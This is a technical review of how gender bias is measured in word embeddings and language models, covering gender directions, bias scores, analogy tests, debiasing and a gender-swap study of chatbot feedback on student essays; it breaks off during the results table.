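In the Google News vectors, the leading component explained most of the variation among the ten differences, far more than any other component. For comparison, Bolukbasi and colleagues averaged the results of 1,000 draws of ten random vectors of length 1. For the random vectors, the share of variation explained fell gradually from one component to the next. Ten such vectors exactly at right angles would each supply 10% of the variation, and random vectors in 300 dimensions come fairly close to that.

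In *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020) later compared the differences of the same ten pairs, also in Google News vectors, and found an average cosine of 0.5. Differences between random words had an average cosine of 0.00, with a standard deviation of 0.09. If any two of the gender differences had a cosine of exactly 0.5, they would lie 60 degrees apart, and the leading component would explain (1 + 9 × 0.5)/10, or 55%, of the variation, a slight majority. Each difference would lie about 42 degrees from the shared direction, with 45% of its squared length perpendicular to it.

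Kresin and colleagues, who used GloVe, word2vec and FastText, report a similar figure of about 48% for the leading component. The first five components explained nearly 80% and the first ten just over 93%. They must have used more than ten pairs, because otherwise the first ten components would explain 100%. The pairs clearly have something in common, but about half of what separates "she" from "he" or "mother" from "father" lies outside the shared direction.

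Random vectors are also a weak comparison, because real words differ from one another in systematic ways. Dev and Phillips (2019), in *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors*, tried stricter controls on GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia. The difference vectors of the ten gendered word pairs define a ten-dimensional subspace of the embedding space. Dev and Phillips projected the whole vocabulary of 100,000 words onto this subspace and measured how widely the words spread in each direction. The spread along the leading direction was almost twice that along the next, and it declined gradually after that.

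Dev and Phillips then repeated the test with other inputs. Pairs of random words, averaged over 100 draws, produced no dominant direction, and neither did random vectors. But ten pairs that each joined a gendered word to a random one, such as "chair" and "woman", still produced one direction that was clearly stronger than the rest, though by a smaller margin than the gendered pairs did. They conclude that there is roughly one important gender direction. The mixed pairs are a reason for some caution, since "chair" and "woman" do not contrast female with male. Part of the direction's dominance may come from something that gendered words share, such as being about people.

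Shuffling the pairs tests whether the shared direction depends on the contrast between female and male words. In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) trained word2vec twenty times on resampled data from 8,888 New York Times articles and repeated the analysis. With the ten original pairs, the first component dominated. When they paired the same twenty words differently, so that "woman" might be paired with "father" instead of "man", the first component no longer dominated, and the words at its two ends no longer divided clearly into female and male.

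If "woman" is m₁ + g/2 and "father" is m₂ − g/2, where m₁ and m₂ are the midpoints of their proper pairs, their difference is g + (m₁ − m₂). The term m₁ − m₂ is a difference in topic, and a badly matched set of ten pairs contains ten different ones. The average of the ten pair differences is the average of the female words minus the average of the male words, so a direction built from group averages doesn't depend on how the words are matched.

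van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, rewrote the experiment from its published description and reproduced the result for gender. For some other sets of words, they found that shuffled pairs had a stronger leading component than the proper ones. Antoniak and Mimno had seen this with pairs for social class, such as "richest" and "poorest". A strong leading component therefore doesn't guarantee that the pairs measure what their author intended.

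The best evidence that the gender direction extends beyond a chosen list of word pairs comes from first names. Dev and Phillips averaged the vectors of ten common male names, did the same for ten common female names, and took the difference between the two averages. The dot product of this direction with the one from word pairs was 0.809, an angle of 36 degrees. Two random directions in 300 dimensions would typically have a dot product of about 0.06, positive or negative. The match is imperfect, perhaps partly because names also carry information about age and ethnicity, which the same study used names to detect.

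### Different pairs, different answers

Bolukbasi and colleagues used a small sample of ten word pairs, which they chose because the words' definitions differ mainly in gender, not at random. Three of the pairs (she–he, her–his and herself–himself) are forms of the same pronouns. Agreement among those three makes the leading component more dominant but doesn't show that the direction extends to other kinds of words. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) applies the same list, except Mary–John, to a language model's internal vectors.

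To measure how much the choice of pair matters, Zhang and colleagues projected 320 occupations onto each of the ten differences and recorded only whether each word leaned female or male. Agreement between the pairs was 0.45, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Only about a quarter of the occupations leaned the same way under all ten. In one version of the score, "surgeon" leaned male when measured with she–he and female with woman–man. Small spelling changes had similar effects. With she–he, "surgeon" leaned male but "surgeons" leaned female.

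These reversals are compatible with a cosine of 0.5 between the differences. For example, the directions (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.87) have a cosine of about 0.5, but a word at (0.5, −0.5) has a projection of 0.5 on the first and −0.18 on the second. The projections have the same sign for words far along the shared direction, such as "waitress", but can have opposite signs for words near the middle, where most occupations are.

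The pairs did poorly with personality traits. Zhang and colleagues tested 58 words based on the Bem Sex Role Inventory, a 1974 questionnaire that lists traits considered desirable for men, such as "assertive", and for women, such as "compassionate". Agreement between the projections and the expected gender averaged only 0.17. Woman–man scored 0.07, close to chance, and mother–father scored highest at 0.45. The average for animal names with a definite sex, such as "lioness", was 0.42. A teacher's comments on an essay are probably more like personality traits than words like "waitress", so the high scores in the 2016 test may be a poor guide to how well the pairs work on feedback.

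These experiments tested one pair at a time, whereas combining ten was meant to average out such disagreements. The combined direction should be steadier, but it still depends on which ten pairs are used. Antoniak and Mimno collected 178 sets of seed words, the words that researchers use to define a concept, from 18 well-known papers. They then measured how close "female" is to a set of unpleasant words in embeddings trained on book reviews. For reviews of romance novels, the result was similar for every list of female words they used, but for history and biography it varied widely. According to *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures* (2021), earlier studies found that word vectors can also change when only the random seed used in training is different.

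In the Google News vectors, the word "male" lies on the female side of zero along the gender direction, though not as far along it as "female". Bolukbasi and colleagues speculated that this is because people write phrases like "male nurse" when the sex is unexpected. A projection of zero is therefore not neutral, and the sign of a single text's projection may mislead. The comparison in the previous section avoids this problem because any offset common to both pieces of feedback cancels in (v − u)·g.

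### What a bias score of 0.08 means

To summarise an embedding in one number, Bolukbasi and colleagues defined

DirectBias = (1/|N|) Σ |cos(w, g)|ᶜ

Here N is the set of words that ought to be neutral, |N| is its size, and the sum runs over every word in it. The exponent c sets how strict the score is. At c = 1, the score is the average absolute value of the cosine between a neutral word and the gender direction. At c = 0, a word counts in full if it has any gender component, however small. For 327 occupations and c = 1, the score was 0.08, and they took this as confirmation that many occupation words have a substantial gender component.

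Whether 0.08 is large depends on what chance would produce. A random vector in 300 dimensions has an average absolute cosine of about √(2/(300π)), or 0.046, with any fixed direction. This is only a rough benchmark, because word vectors are not randomly distributed, but it suggests that more than half of the 0.08 could arise without any link between occupations and gender. A cosine of 0.08 also corresponds to only 0.64% of a word vector's squared length. The ordering of the occupations is better evidence of stereotyping, since it matched people's ratings to some extent.

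Mirzaev and colleagues confirmed that a DirectBias score cannot be interpreted on its own. They trained embeddings of different sizes on the same 23,000 Wikipedia articles and found that DirectBias shrank towards zero as the number of dimensions grew, though the ranking of occupations was fairly stable from 128 dimensions upwards. Cosines between arbitrary words shrink in the same way, so the lower scores did not mean that the text was less biased. In their tests, the number of dimensions affected the score more than the choice of text did, and it could change whether Twitter or Wikipedia came out as more biased.

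When the gender pairs and the neutral words were also resampled, an apparent difference between Reddit's politics and pictures forums was well within the resulting variation, while the difference between programming and politics was clearly significant. Comparing two embeddings, or two sets of texts, therefore requires using the same embedding settings for both and estimating how much the result varies with the word lists.

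Other scores have related weaknesses. The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) compares two groups of target words, such as career words and family words, without fitting a direction. It scores each target word by its average cosine with one set of words minus its average cosine with another. *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (2019) proves that this test systematically overestimates bias. With contrived word sets, the test can make almost any word look gendered relative to another.

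The same paper proposes a replacement, relational inner product association, which projects a word onto the difference between the two vectors in a single pair without first scaling the vectors to length 1. By this measure, word2vec did not, on average, make most words more gendered than they were in the training text, but it did amplify gender in words that were gendered by definition or already biased. The new score still depends on the choice of pair. When Zhang and colleagues replaced man–woman with king–queen, which the score's proponents had described as nearly equivalent, 91 of the 320 occupations changed gender.

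### The analogy test and its critics

The most famous evidence for a gender direction is the analogy in the 2016 paper's title, "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker". The program arrived at "homemaker" by subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "computer programmer", adding the vector for "woman" and finding the nearest word.

Software that solves word analogies usually excludes the three words in the question from its answers. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, removed this restriction and got "computer programmer" for "man is to computer programmer as woman is to …". For "man is to doctor as woman is to …", they got "gynecologist" with the restriction and "doctor" without it. The restricted software could not return the unbiased answer, so the absence of that answer is not evidence of bias.

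The restriction stops the program from answering an analogy with a word from the question. Without it, accuracy on a standard set of analogies, most of which have four different words, fell from 74% to 21%, often because the program repeated one of the question's words. Bolukbasi and colleagues had mentioned the restriction and the reason for it in an appendix. But the drop also shows that adding the difference between "man" and "woman" to a word's vector usually moves it so little that the starting word is still the nearest one.

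Zhang and colleagues attribute the "homemaker" result to the similarity between "man" and "woman", which have a cosine of 0.77, compared with 0.13 for random words. Subtracting "man" from "computer programmer" and adding "woman" therefore changes the vector little, and the program returns a nearby word. "Homemaker" is nearby, with a cosine of 0.50 to "computer programmer". The same arithmetic turns "apple" into "apples", which has nothing to do with gender. Across 550 word pairs unrelated to gender, moving from "man" to "woman" produced the second word from the first 22% of the time, and 76% of the time for plurals. Similarity is probably not the whole explanation for "homemaker", since the step towards "woman" can still affect which nearby word ranks first, and the two effects cannot be separated using a single analogy.

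Bolukbasi and colleagues also ran a more systematic test, searching for pairs of words whose difference was as nearly parallel as possible to she–he. They considered only words no more than 1 apart in Euclidean distance, which for these vectors means a cosine of at least 0.5. Ten people rated each of the top 150 pairs. At least five raters judged the pair appropriate in 72 cases, such as queen–king, and stereotyped in 29, such as sewing–carpentry. This gives a count instead of a handpicked example, but the cut-off again favours words that are similar for any reason.

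The choice of question can also decide the result. Nissim and colleagues describe a 2019 paper on racial bias whose first version accidentally ran its analogies backwards and still reported biased answers, by picking them from further down the list. Both sets of critics accept that embeddings contain social bias but object to using analogies to measure it. This objection does not apply to the principal component analysis, which does not use analogies.

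### What removing the direction leaves behind

If gender lay entirely along g, removing that direction would remove gender from the embedding. Bolukbasi and colleagues removed it from words that ought to be neutral by replacing each word's vector w with w − (w·g)g and scaling the result back to length 1. They also adjusted pairs such as grandmother–grandfather so that every neutral word was equally close to both words in a pair. The share of stereotyped pairs among the top 150 analogies fell from 19% to 6%, while scores on standard tests of word meaning hardly changed.

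Dev and Phillips removed the gender direction from every word and then used WEAT to measure the association between gender and career or family words. The score, where zero would mean no association, fell from 1.62 to 1.23, about three quarters of its original value.

Kresin and colleagues removed more and more components from three embeddings. The average projection of neutral words onto the gender direction fell to near zero after the first removal and stayed there. They present this as support for the idea that direct bias lies mainly in one direction, but the result is almost guaranteed by arithmetic, since a vector has no projection on a direction that has been subtracted from it. The WEAT scores are more informative because they fell slowly and unevenly, sometimes rising again as more components were removed, and removing any single component made little difference. Meanwhile, the words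 moved further from their original positions and lost more of their old neighbours.

*Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* proves that, for models such as word2vec and GloVe and under certain conditions, removing the gender direction is equivalent to training on text that is unbiased with respect to the words that define that direction. The guarantee covers only associations with "she", "he" and the other chosen words. Gender associations can also involve many words outside the list, which is why Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg argued in 2019 that removal hides bias more than it eliminates it.

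Dev and Phillips ran an experiment that resembles the essay swap. Before training an embedding, they took a list of 75 gendered pairs and replaced each listed word in Wikipedia with its partner half of the time, so that "he was a doctor" might become "she was a doctor". This evened out the contexts in which the listed words appeared. The leading component became less dominant but did not disappear, and the WEAT score was still 1.16. The list left out first names and the many other words from which a reader might guess someone's gender. Two pieces of feedback could therefore have the same projection on g and still differ in ways that correlate with gender.

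## Gender directions in modern language models, and scoring text against them

Unlike word2vec, later language models give "nurse" different vectors in "the nurse finished his shift" and "the nurse finished her shift". A gender direction found in fixed word vectors may therefore be missing from these models, or may change from sentence to sentence.

### Early tests on ELMo and BERT

ELMo, introduced in 2018, was one of the first widely used models of this kind. In *Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2019) took 400 sentences containing a gendered word, swapped the gendered words and compared the vectors of the occupation words before and after. For example, changing "she" to "he" in "The developer corrected the secretary because she made a mistake" gives "secretary" a different vector. Principal component analysis of these differences found two strong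 components. In a plot of a few test sentences, the first component separated female contexts from male ones, and the second separated words like "nurse" and "cashier" from words like "lawyer" and "developer".

Zhao and colleagues contrast this with the single component in older word vectors, but the older analysis, by Bolukbasi and colleagues, compared "she" with "he", whereas the ELMo analysis compared "secretary" in one sentence with "secretary" in another. The ELMo analysis measured how a pronoun's gender spreads to nearby words. The spread was strong. A classifier that saw only the vector of an occupation word identified the person's gender correctly in 95% of male cases and 81% of female ones. Changing one pronoun in a gender-swap experiment can therefore alter the vectors of words that were not swapped.

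In *Investigating Gender Bias in BERT*, Bhardwaj, Majumder and Poria (2021) estimated a separate gender direction at each of BERT's layers, the successive stages at which the model recomputes every word's vector. They wrote two matching sentences, one containing eleven female words and the other their male partners, and analysed the differences. At every layer, the leading component of these differences separated about 1,000 other male and female words well. It also stayed close to the leading component at the initial layer, where vectors do not yet depend on context, so much of the gender information seems to come from the word itself. However, the estimates rely on a single pair of sentences, and other sentences might have given different directions.

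Bhardwaj and colleagues then trained small networks to predict, from BERT's vectors, how strongly a tweet expressed an emotion. They gave these networks sentences that differed only in gender. The anger predictor rated the male version higher in 366 of 385 comparisons. When they removed the gender direction at every layer, that number fell to 212, and the predictor remained about as accurate on real tweets.

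The choice of layer could reverse the result. For sentences about anger, a sentiment predictor using BERT's final layer gave the male version the higher score in 258 of 385 comparisons, while one using the layer before it gave the female version the higher score in 269. Reports of bias measured from a model's internal vectors therefore need to name the layer used.

### Hidden states in four newer models

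*On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* covers four open models released in 2024, all much smaller than today's leading models: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, OLMo-7B and Phi-3.5-mini. The researchers used nine of the ten gender pairs from 2016, leaving out Mary–John because they planned to test the direction on first names.

To get one vector per word, they had to average over contexts. For each word, they collected 3,000 Wikipedia sentences that contained it and 3,000 that originally contained its partner, with the gendered words swapped. Both words in a pair therefore had the same 6,000 contexts, so the difference between their averages could not come from the topics they usually appear with. They then subtracted each pair's midpoint from its two vectors and found the leading principal component, as Bolukbasi and colleagues had done.

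This component explained between 32% and 42% of the variation. In three of the models, it explained far more than any other component, but in Mistral the second component was also fairly strong. Ten pairs of random words in Llama produced no such dominant component. The gender pairs still seem to have less in common than they do in word2vec. If all nine differences had the same length and the same angle between any two of them, shares of 32% and 42% would correspond to cosines of about 0.24 and 0.35. Zhang and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.5 in the Google News vectors.

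A dominant component need not represent gender, so the researchers tested the candidates on 470 first names. They averaged each name's vector over 240 sentences and trained classifiers to predict whether most Americans with that name were female. Some classifiers saw the whole vector, while others saw one number, its projection onto a single direction. These are the shares of names that logistic regression, a standard classifier, got right:

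| Model | Whole vector | Leading component | Second component | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.5% | 75.2% | 50.8% | 47.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.0% | 67.8% | 58.4% | 55.2% |
| OLMo-7B | 76.6% | 80.6% | 55.5% | 56.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65.7% | 70.6% | 49.1% | 55.6% |

Classifying names by a single number worked about as well as using the whole vector in Llama and better in OLMo and Phi, perhaps because about 330 training names are too few for a classifier with thousands of inputs. In Mistral, accuracy was six points lower with the single number. Averaging the two components worked less well than using the leading one alone, so the researchers chose the leading component for all four models. They hadn't used names to estimate this component, so the results are good evidence that the direction represents gender more widely, although it still misclassified between a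 fifth and a third of the names.

The projections also reflected how gendered each name is. They correlated strongly with the percentage of people with that name who are female, and with the probability the model gave to "female" when asked whether the name was male or female.

Mentioning an occupation could move a name's vector along the gender direction. Each prompt gave a person's name, then an occupation, then the name again. These models process text from left to right, so only the second mention can reflect the occupation. Mostly female occupations such as nursing moved the vector towards the female end, and mostly male ones towards the male end. The model's stated probability that the person was female changed in the same way. Gender-ambiguous names moved most, while strongly male or female names moved little except in OLMo.

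### From hidden states to behaviour

The same researchers tested whether a name's position along the direction predicted biased behaviour. They took 270 real biographies for each of 28 occupations, with names and pronouns removed. They inserted each of the 470 names into every biography and asked the model for the person's occupation, which came to about 3.6 million prompts per model.

Llama identified pastors correctly more often when they had male names and dietitians more often when they had female ones. The correlation between how female a name was and how often Llama answered correctly was −0.55 for pastors and 0.68 for dietitians. For one dietitian's biography, Llama answered "personal trainer" when the name was Duc, Hunter or Dakota, and "dietitian" when it was Ivory, Laquinta or Bonnie. That biography mentioned the writer's pregnancy, however, so a male name also made the text less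 coherent.

For each occupation, the researchers then correlated the names' projections with the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. If the gender direction explained the bias, these internal correlations should match those measured from the model's behaviour. They matched moderately well, with a rank correlation across the 28 occupations of 0.61 for Llama and 0.76 for Mistral. The internal measure missed bias for some occupations, such as nurses and journalists, and falsely indicated bias for physicians and accountants.

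The results do not show that the projection causes the behaviour. Names also carry information about ethnicity and age, and the researchers did not test whether moving a name's vector along the direction changes the answer. They conclude that detecting bias reliably from these internal representations remains difficult.

### From single words to whole passages

Word vectors and hidden states both have a rough gender direction, but a signed score for a chatbot's feedback usually depends instead on a gender direction for whole passages in a separate, often commercial, embedding model.

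For a passage vector made by averaging word vectors, the direction carries over automatically. If a passage has n words and a swap changes "he" to "she" k times, its vector moves by

(k/n) × (she − he)

If a passage's vector is the average of its word vectors, replacing one word with another three times in 300 words moves that average by 1% of the difference between the two words' vectors, always in the same direction. A sentence-embedding model processes the whole passage through a network, so the same three replacements could have different effects in different passages.

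In *Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi*, Kumar, Gautam and colleagues (2026) checked IndicSBERT, an open sentence-embedding model for Indian languages, before using it to score stories. For each male or female word, they measured how much closer it was to sentences containing male stereotypes than to sentences containing female ones. The two groups of words differed on this measure by 0.94 standard deviations in English and 0.93 in Hindi. In early trials on stories, another embedding model, LaBSE, separated male-leaning from female-leaning text less clearly than IndicSBERT did. The check used only single words and very short sentences, so it provides little evidence about how well IndicSBERT would score paragraphs of feedback.

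None of these studies tested passages in OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, the commercial model that Du and colleagues used, and results from other models cannot replace such a test. Without access to the model's internals, one could embed the 600 original essays and their swapped versions, estimate a shared direction from half of the pairs, and check whether it separates the two versions in the other half. Essays with the same number of non-gendered words changed would provide a control.

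### Why a difference of similarities is a projection

Many signed scores subtract a text's cosine similarity to a female reference vector from its similarity to a male one, so a positive score means that the text leans male. Let x, m and f be the text and the two references, all scaled to length 1. The cosine between vectors of length 1 is their dot product, so

cos(x, m) − cos(x, f) = x·m − x·f = x·(m − f)

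The vector m − f runs from the female reference to the male one, so the score is the projection of the text onto that direction, multiplied by the length of m − f. This is the same operation as projecting onto g, except that the male end is now positive.

The multiplication affects comparisons between scores from different pairs of references. Two references with a cosine of 0.5 are 1 apart, while two with a cosine of 0.98 are 0.2 apart. A text with a projection of 0.1 scores 0.1 with the first pair and 0.02 with the second. Dividing the score by the length of m − f removes this effect.

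Squared Euclidean distances give the same quantity. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 minus twice the dot product, so

|x − f|² − |x − m|² = (2 − 2x·f) − (2 − 2x·m) = 2x·(m − f)

Subtracting the distance to the male reference from the distance to the female reference gives a higher score to texts closer to the male reference. The result is exactly twice the cosine score.

The equality does not hold for unsquared distances. Let m be (0.8, 0.6) and f be (0.6, 0.8). The texts (1, 0) and (0, −1) both have a cosine score of 0.2. Subtracting the Euclidean distance to m from the distance to f gives 0.26 for the first text and 0.11 for the second, which is further from both references. This difference always has the same sign as the cosine score, but its size also depends on how far the text is from the references.

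In *Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models with a Gender-Equalizing Loss Function*, Qian, Muaz and colleagues (2019) scored occupation words using unsquared distances and described the result as equivalent to the 2016 projection. They also took the absolute value of each difference, so the scores show how strongly each word leans toward a gender, but not which gender.

Their experiment also shows that a score for embeddings can improve much more than the text a model writes. They trained a language model on news articles with a penalty for giving unequal probabilities to pairs such as "he" and "she". The smallest penalty cut the embedding score from 0.528 to 0.077. Another score measured how unevenly neutral words appeared near male and female words in the model's writing, and it fell only from 0.531 to 0.492.

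For the teacher's two pieces of feedback, u and v, the signed scores differ by (v − u)·(m − f). As with g, any lean that u and v share cancels out, but feedback that mentions "the Seagoing Cowgirls" will probably score as more female because it repeats a gendered word from the essay. Removing gendered words before embedding the feedback would help separate this effect from a change in tone.

### Association tests for words and sentences

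The association test WEAT, which Aylin Caliskan and colleagues introduced in 2017, applies the same idea to groups of words. Caglidil, Ostendorff and Rehm (2024), in *Investigating Gender Bias in Turkish Language Models*, describe the procedure and adapt it to Turkish. It needs two lists of target words, X and Y, such as male and female names, and two lists of attribute words, A and B, such as career words and family words. Each name w gets the score

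s(w, A, B) = average of cos(w, a) over A − average of cos(w, b) over B

When all the vectors have length 1, this is the dot product of w with the average career vector minus the average family vector. It is again a projection onto a difference vector, this time one that runs from family to career. The test then compares the two groups of names:

d = (average s over X − average s over Y) / standard deviation of s over all the names

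A positive d means that the male names are more strongly associated with career words than the female names are. A permutation test on the names gives the p-value.

This d resembles Cohen's d, but its denominator is the spread of all the names together, which includes the difference between the groups. It therefore cannot exceed 2, however far apart the groups are, and the usual labels of small, medium and large do not quite apply.

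The Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), which Chandler May and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses the same formulas but puts each word into several simple sentences, such as "This is John", "Lisa is here" and "This is a home". These sentences are meant to give a context-dependent model some context while adding as little meaning as possible.

One problem with these templates is that they multiply the data without adding much information. "This is John" and "John is here" concern the same name, but a permutation test that shuffles sentences treats them as separate observations, which tends to lower the p-value. The Turkish results fit this explanation. Caglidil and colleagues found that, across seven language models, sentence tests were more often significant, while word tests tended to have larger effects. For the association of gender with science and art, the multilingual models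 gave highly significant results with sentences but no significant results with words. The sentence context may also have contributed, but its effect is hard to separate from that of repetition when both the form and the number of items change.

The templates also add similarity that has nothing to do with gender. "This is Amy" and "This is a home" share two words, and how much this raises their cosine depends on the model. Some template sentences, such as "Management is here", are unlike ordinary writing, so a test could miss associations that appear only in realistic contexts.

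May and colleagues also wrote fuller templates, such as "Lisa is an engineer" and "The engineer is unproductive", to test whether a model associates women in a male-dominated job with incompetence. These templates are closer to real situations, but each covers only one situation. The choice of names also affects the results. In the Turkish version of these tests, traditional names gave more significant results than a mixed list.

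### Scoring a story by its most extreme sentence

WEAT and SEAT test an embedding model with fixed lists. To measure bias in a language model's writing, researchers keep the embedding model and references fixed and vary the text. Kumar and colleagues did this with 23,400 short texts in English and Hindi from six language models. Each prompt described a worker in India, such as a nurse writing a patient report, and could specify gender and one of 18 personality descriptions, half for people high in a trait and half for people low in one. The traits came from the HEXACO model (which includes agreeableness and openness) and the "Dark Triad" of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy.

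The team compiled about 200 stereotyped words for each gender in each language, put them into short sentences and averaged the embeddings into a male and a female centroid. They scored each sentence in a story by its cosine similarity to the male centroid minus that to the female centroid. They used the score of the most extreme sentence, including its sign, as the story's score because they reasoned that this sentence probably affects a reader's impression most.

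Suppose a seven-sentence story has scores of 0.02, 0.01, 0.02, 0.01, 0.02, 0.01 and −0.03. Six sentences lean slightly male, and the average is about 0.009, but the story's score is −0.03, which counts as female. If a small rewording changes the last score from −0.03 to −0.019, the story's score jumps to 0.02, while the average rises by less than 0.002.

The rule also makes neutral text look gendered. If a neutral story had seven independent sentence scores, normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.02, the story would typically score about 0.033 in one direction or the other, while the average of its sentences would typically be only about 0.005 from zero. Longer texts are also more likely to contain an extreme sentence. This problem is limited here because all the stories had six to eight sentences, but it could matter for feedback of varying length.

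Kumar and colleagues tested other rules and found that the most extreme sentence and the average agreed on a story's direction 87% of the time, so about one story in eight changed direction. With the median sentence, agreement fell to 77%. They conclude that the rule does not drive their findings, but acknowledge that other rules might lead to different conclusions. These agreement rates are not enough to rule that out, because the personality effects were often no larger than the disagreement between rules. For GPT-5 nano in English, for example, adding a personality raised the share of male-leaning stories from 57% to 65%.

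Part of that rise could come from a difference in gender between the two groups of stories. A third of the stories without a personality had no stated gender, while every story with a personality was about a man or a woman. Stating that the worker was male changed the score more than stating that the worker was female, so leaving out the neutral workers would raise the average score slightly even if personality had no effect.

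The paper's text says that every model leaned male when the prompt gave no personality, but its detailed results show exceptions. Gemma leaned female in English (67% of its stories), and Falcon leaned female in both languages. With 150 such stories per model and language, a share between about 42% and 58% is compatible with an even split, so several of the smaller male leans may be due to chance.

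The personality results are also hard to interpret as stereotyping. Machiavellianism and psychopathy moved scores towards the male centroid, but so did agreeableness, honesty–humility and conscientiousness, by similar amounts. Openness and emotionality moved them towards the female centroid.

The word lists may explain some of this. The English male list contains "compassionate", while its Hindi equivalent is on the female list. "Help", "protect" and "kiss" are on both English lists, so they contribute little to the difference between the centroids. The Hindi male list also includes many words about mathematics, tools and sport, so a sentence on those subjects could score as male regardless of what it implies about men.

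Using centroids can also introduce an offset. Cosine similarity divides by the centroid's length, and a list of more varied words has a shorter centroid. Suppose a sentence has an average cosine of 0.3 with the words in each list, but the male centroid has a length of 0.9 and the female one 0.6. WEAT's formula gives 0, while the centroid formula gives 0.3/0.9 − 0.3/0.6, or about −0.17, so the sentence appears to lean female only because the female list is more varied.

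The team also asked three people to compare 100 pairs of stories, each with the same occupation and gender but only one with a personality. A majority judged the story with a personality more stereotyped in 66% of the English pairs and 72% of the Hindi ones. This supports the claim that personality prompts increase stereotyping. But the paper does not report whether they chose the stories with the more extreme scores, so their judgments do not validate the score.

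### Comparing sets of words

In *More of the Same*, Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and Llama-3.1-70B for biographies and character descriptions of people in 63 occupations, without mentioning gender in the prompts. They then used pronouns and titles to sort the results by gender. On average, the models described more women than men, and women's share of the descriptions was often well above their share of the American workforce. The team also examined whether the models described women and men differently.

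They first found the marked words for each occupation, which are the words a model used significantly more often for one gender. They used the same method on prompts that explicitly asked for a woman or a man to get two reference lists. If a model wrote about women the same way whether or not the prompt asked for one, its marked words for women should be similar in both cases.

To compare the lists, the team used Chamfer distance on word2vec vectors. For each word in a list C, one finds the closest word in a reference list T, and then averages these smallest distances:

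CH(C, T) = (1/|C|) Σ min d(c, t)

Here |C| is the number of words in C, the sum runs over every word c in C, the minimum is over every word t in T, and d is cosine distance. The score for C is its Chamfer distance to the female reference list minus its Chamfer distance to the male list, so a negative score means C is closer to the female list.

Suppose C contains only "empathy" and "clinic". If their nearest words on the female list are 0.2 and 0.5 away, the Chamfer distance to that list is 0.35. If their nearest words on the male list are 0.7 and 0.4 away, the distance to that list is 0.55. The score is then −0.20.

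WEAT averages over all pairs of words, which suits lists on a single theme, such as family, but marked words can cover many themes. If two lists both consist of "yoga" and "awards", and those words are 0.9 apart, the average distance over all four pairs is 0.45 even though the lists are identical. Their Chamfer distance is 0, because it compares each word only with its nearest neighbour in the other list. That neighbour can differ from word to word, so the score no longer corresponds to a single direction.

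In every occupation and model that Mickel and colleagues could test, the words for women were closer to the female reference list and the words for men were closer to the male one. The differences between women's and men's scores were highly statistically significant in all three models (p < 10⁻¹⁵). The gap was wider in GPT-4o mini than in GPT-3.5, but the evidence for this was much weaker (p = 0.034 for women and 0.037 for men). These tests covered fewer than 36 of the 63 occupations because the others had too few women or too few men.

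The team also grouped the marked words by meaning, which lets readers judge whether a given difference is a stereotype. Words about empathy, yoga, passion, diversity and inspiration were more common for women, and words about sports were more common for men.

The test uses only words already selected for differing by gender, so it does not measure how much of a biography differs. Part of the similarity may come from obvious gender cues. The team removed pronouns before computing the distances, but the published lists of marked words still include first names such as Ellie and Jason, and one of the common groups contains "woman" and "female".

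The length of the reference lists also affects the scores. Adding words to a list can reduce the distance to its nearest word but never increase it, so a longer female list would make every set of words look more female. Because this would shift the scores for women and men in the same direction, the gap between them is better evidence of bias than the sign of either score.

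## A controlled experiment: feedback on essays with the gender words swapped

Signed scores and lists of marked words need reference material for each gender. Du and colleagues used none in their main test, which measured only how much a chatbot's feedback differed when they changed the gender in the essay or the prompt.

### The essays, the swaps and the invented students

The essays came from Automated Essay Scoring 2.0, a public set of about 24,000 argumentative essays by school students. Du and colleagues cite the PERSUADE 2.0 corpus as its source. According to *A large-scale corpus for assessing written argumentation*, that corpus contains over 25,000 essays by American students in grades 6 to 12, written on 15 set topics. Du and colleagues picked 300 essays with male words and 300 with female words. Only 0.84% of the words in the sample were gendered, or about three words in a 350-word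 essay.

The first experiment tested implicit cues, meaning gendered words inside the essay. The swaps used a list of 192 word pairs from earlier research on gender-neutral embeddings, mostly pronouns, family words and occupations. In one essay, a woman who is late for work fixes her hair while her driverless car takes her there, and in the edited version a man does the same. The prompt gave no information about the essay's writer.

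The second experiment tested explicit gender cues. The chatbot received each of the 600 essays three times, unedited, each time with a different invented author. In one prompt, the author was John, from an all-boys school, and in another, Emily, from an all-girls school. In the neutral prompt, the author was Alex, from a mixed school, and the pronoun was "their".

The six language models that wrote the feedback came from OpenAI, DeepSeek, Google and Meta. Du and colleagues left the setting that controls randomness at its default, because teachers rarely change it. Each model produced 3,000 pieces of feedback for the two experiments, plus more for the repeat baseline. The results come from an earlier generation of models, which developers have since replaced.

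### What moved and what did not

The table shows the change in average cosine distance relative to the average over 5,000 random shuffles. A positive number means the two groups of feedback were further apart than the shuffled groups were on average.

| Language model | Male words changed to female | Female words changed to male | Author given as John or Emily |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.0094 (d = 0.26) | −0.0002 (p = 0.14) | 0.0070 (d = 0.20) |
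| GPT-4o mini | 0.0091 (d = 0.28) | −0.0013 (p = 0.07) | 0.0164 (d = 0.62) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.0084 (d = 0.29) | −0.0001 (p = 0.33) | −0.0001 (d = 0.00) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen | 0.0076 (d = 0.28) | −0.0002 (p = 0.08) | −0.0001 (d = 0.00) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0107 (d = 0.29) | −0.0003 (p = 0.06) | −0.0002 (d = 0.00) |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.0075 (d = 0.27) | −0.0003 (p = 0.06) | 0.0295 (d = 1.19) |

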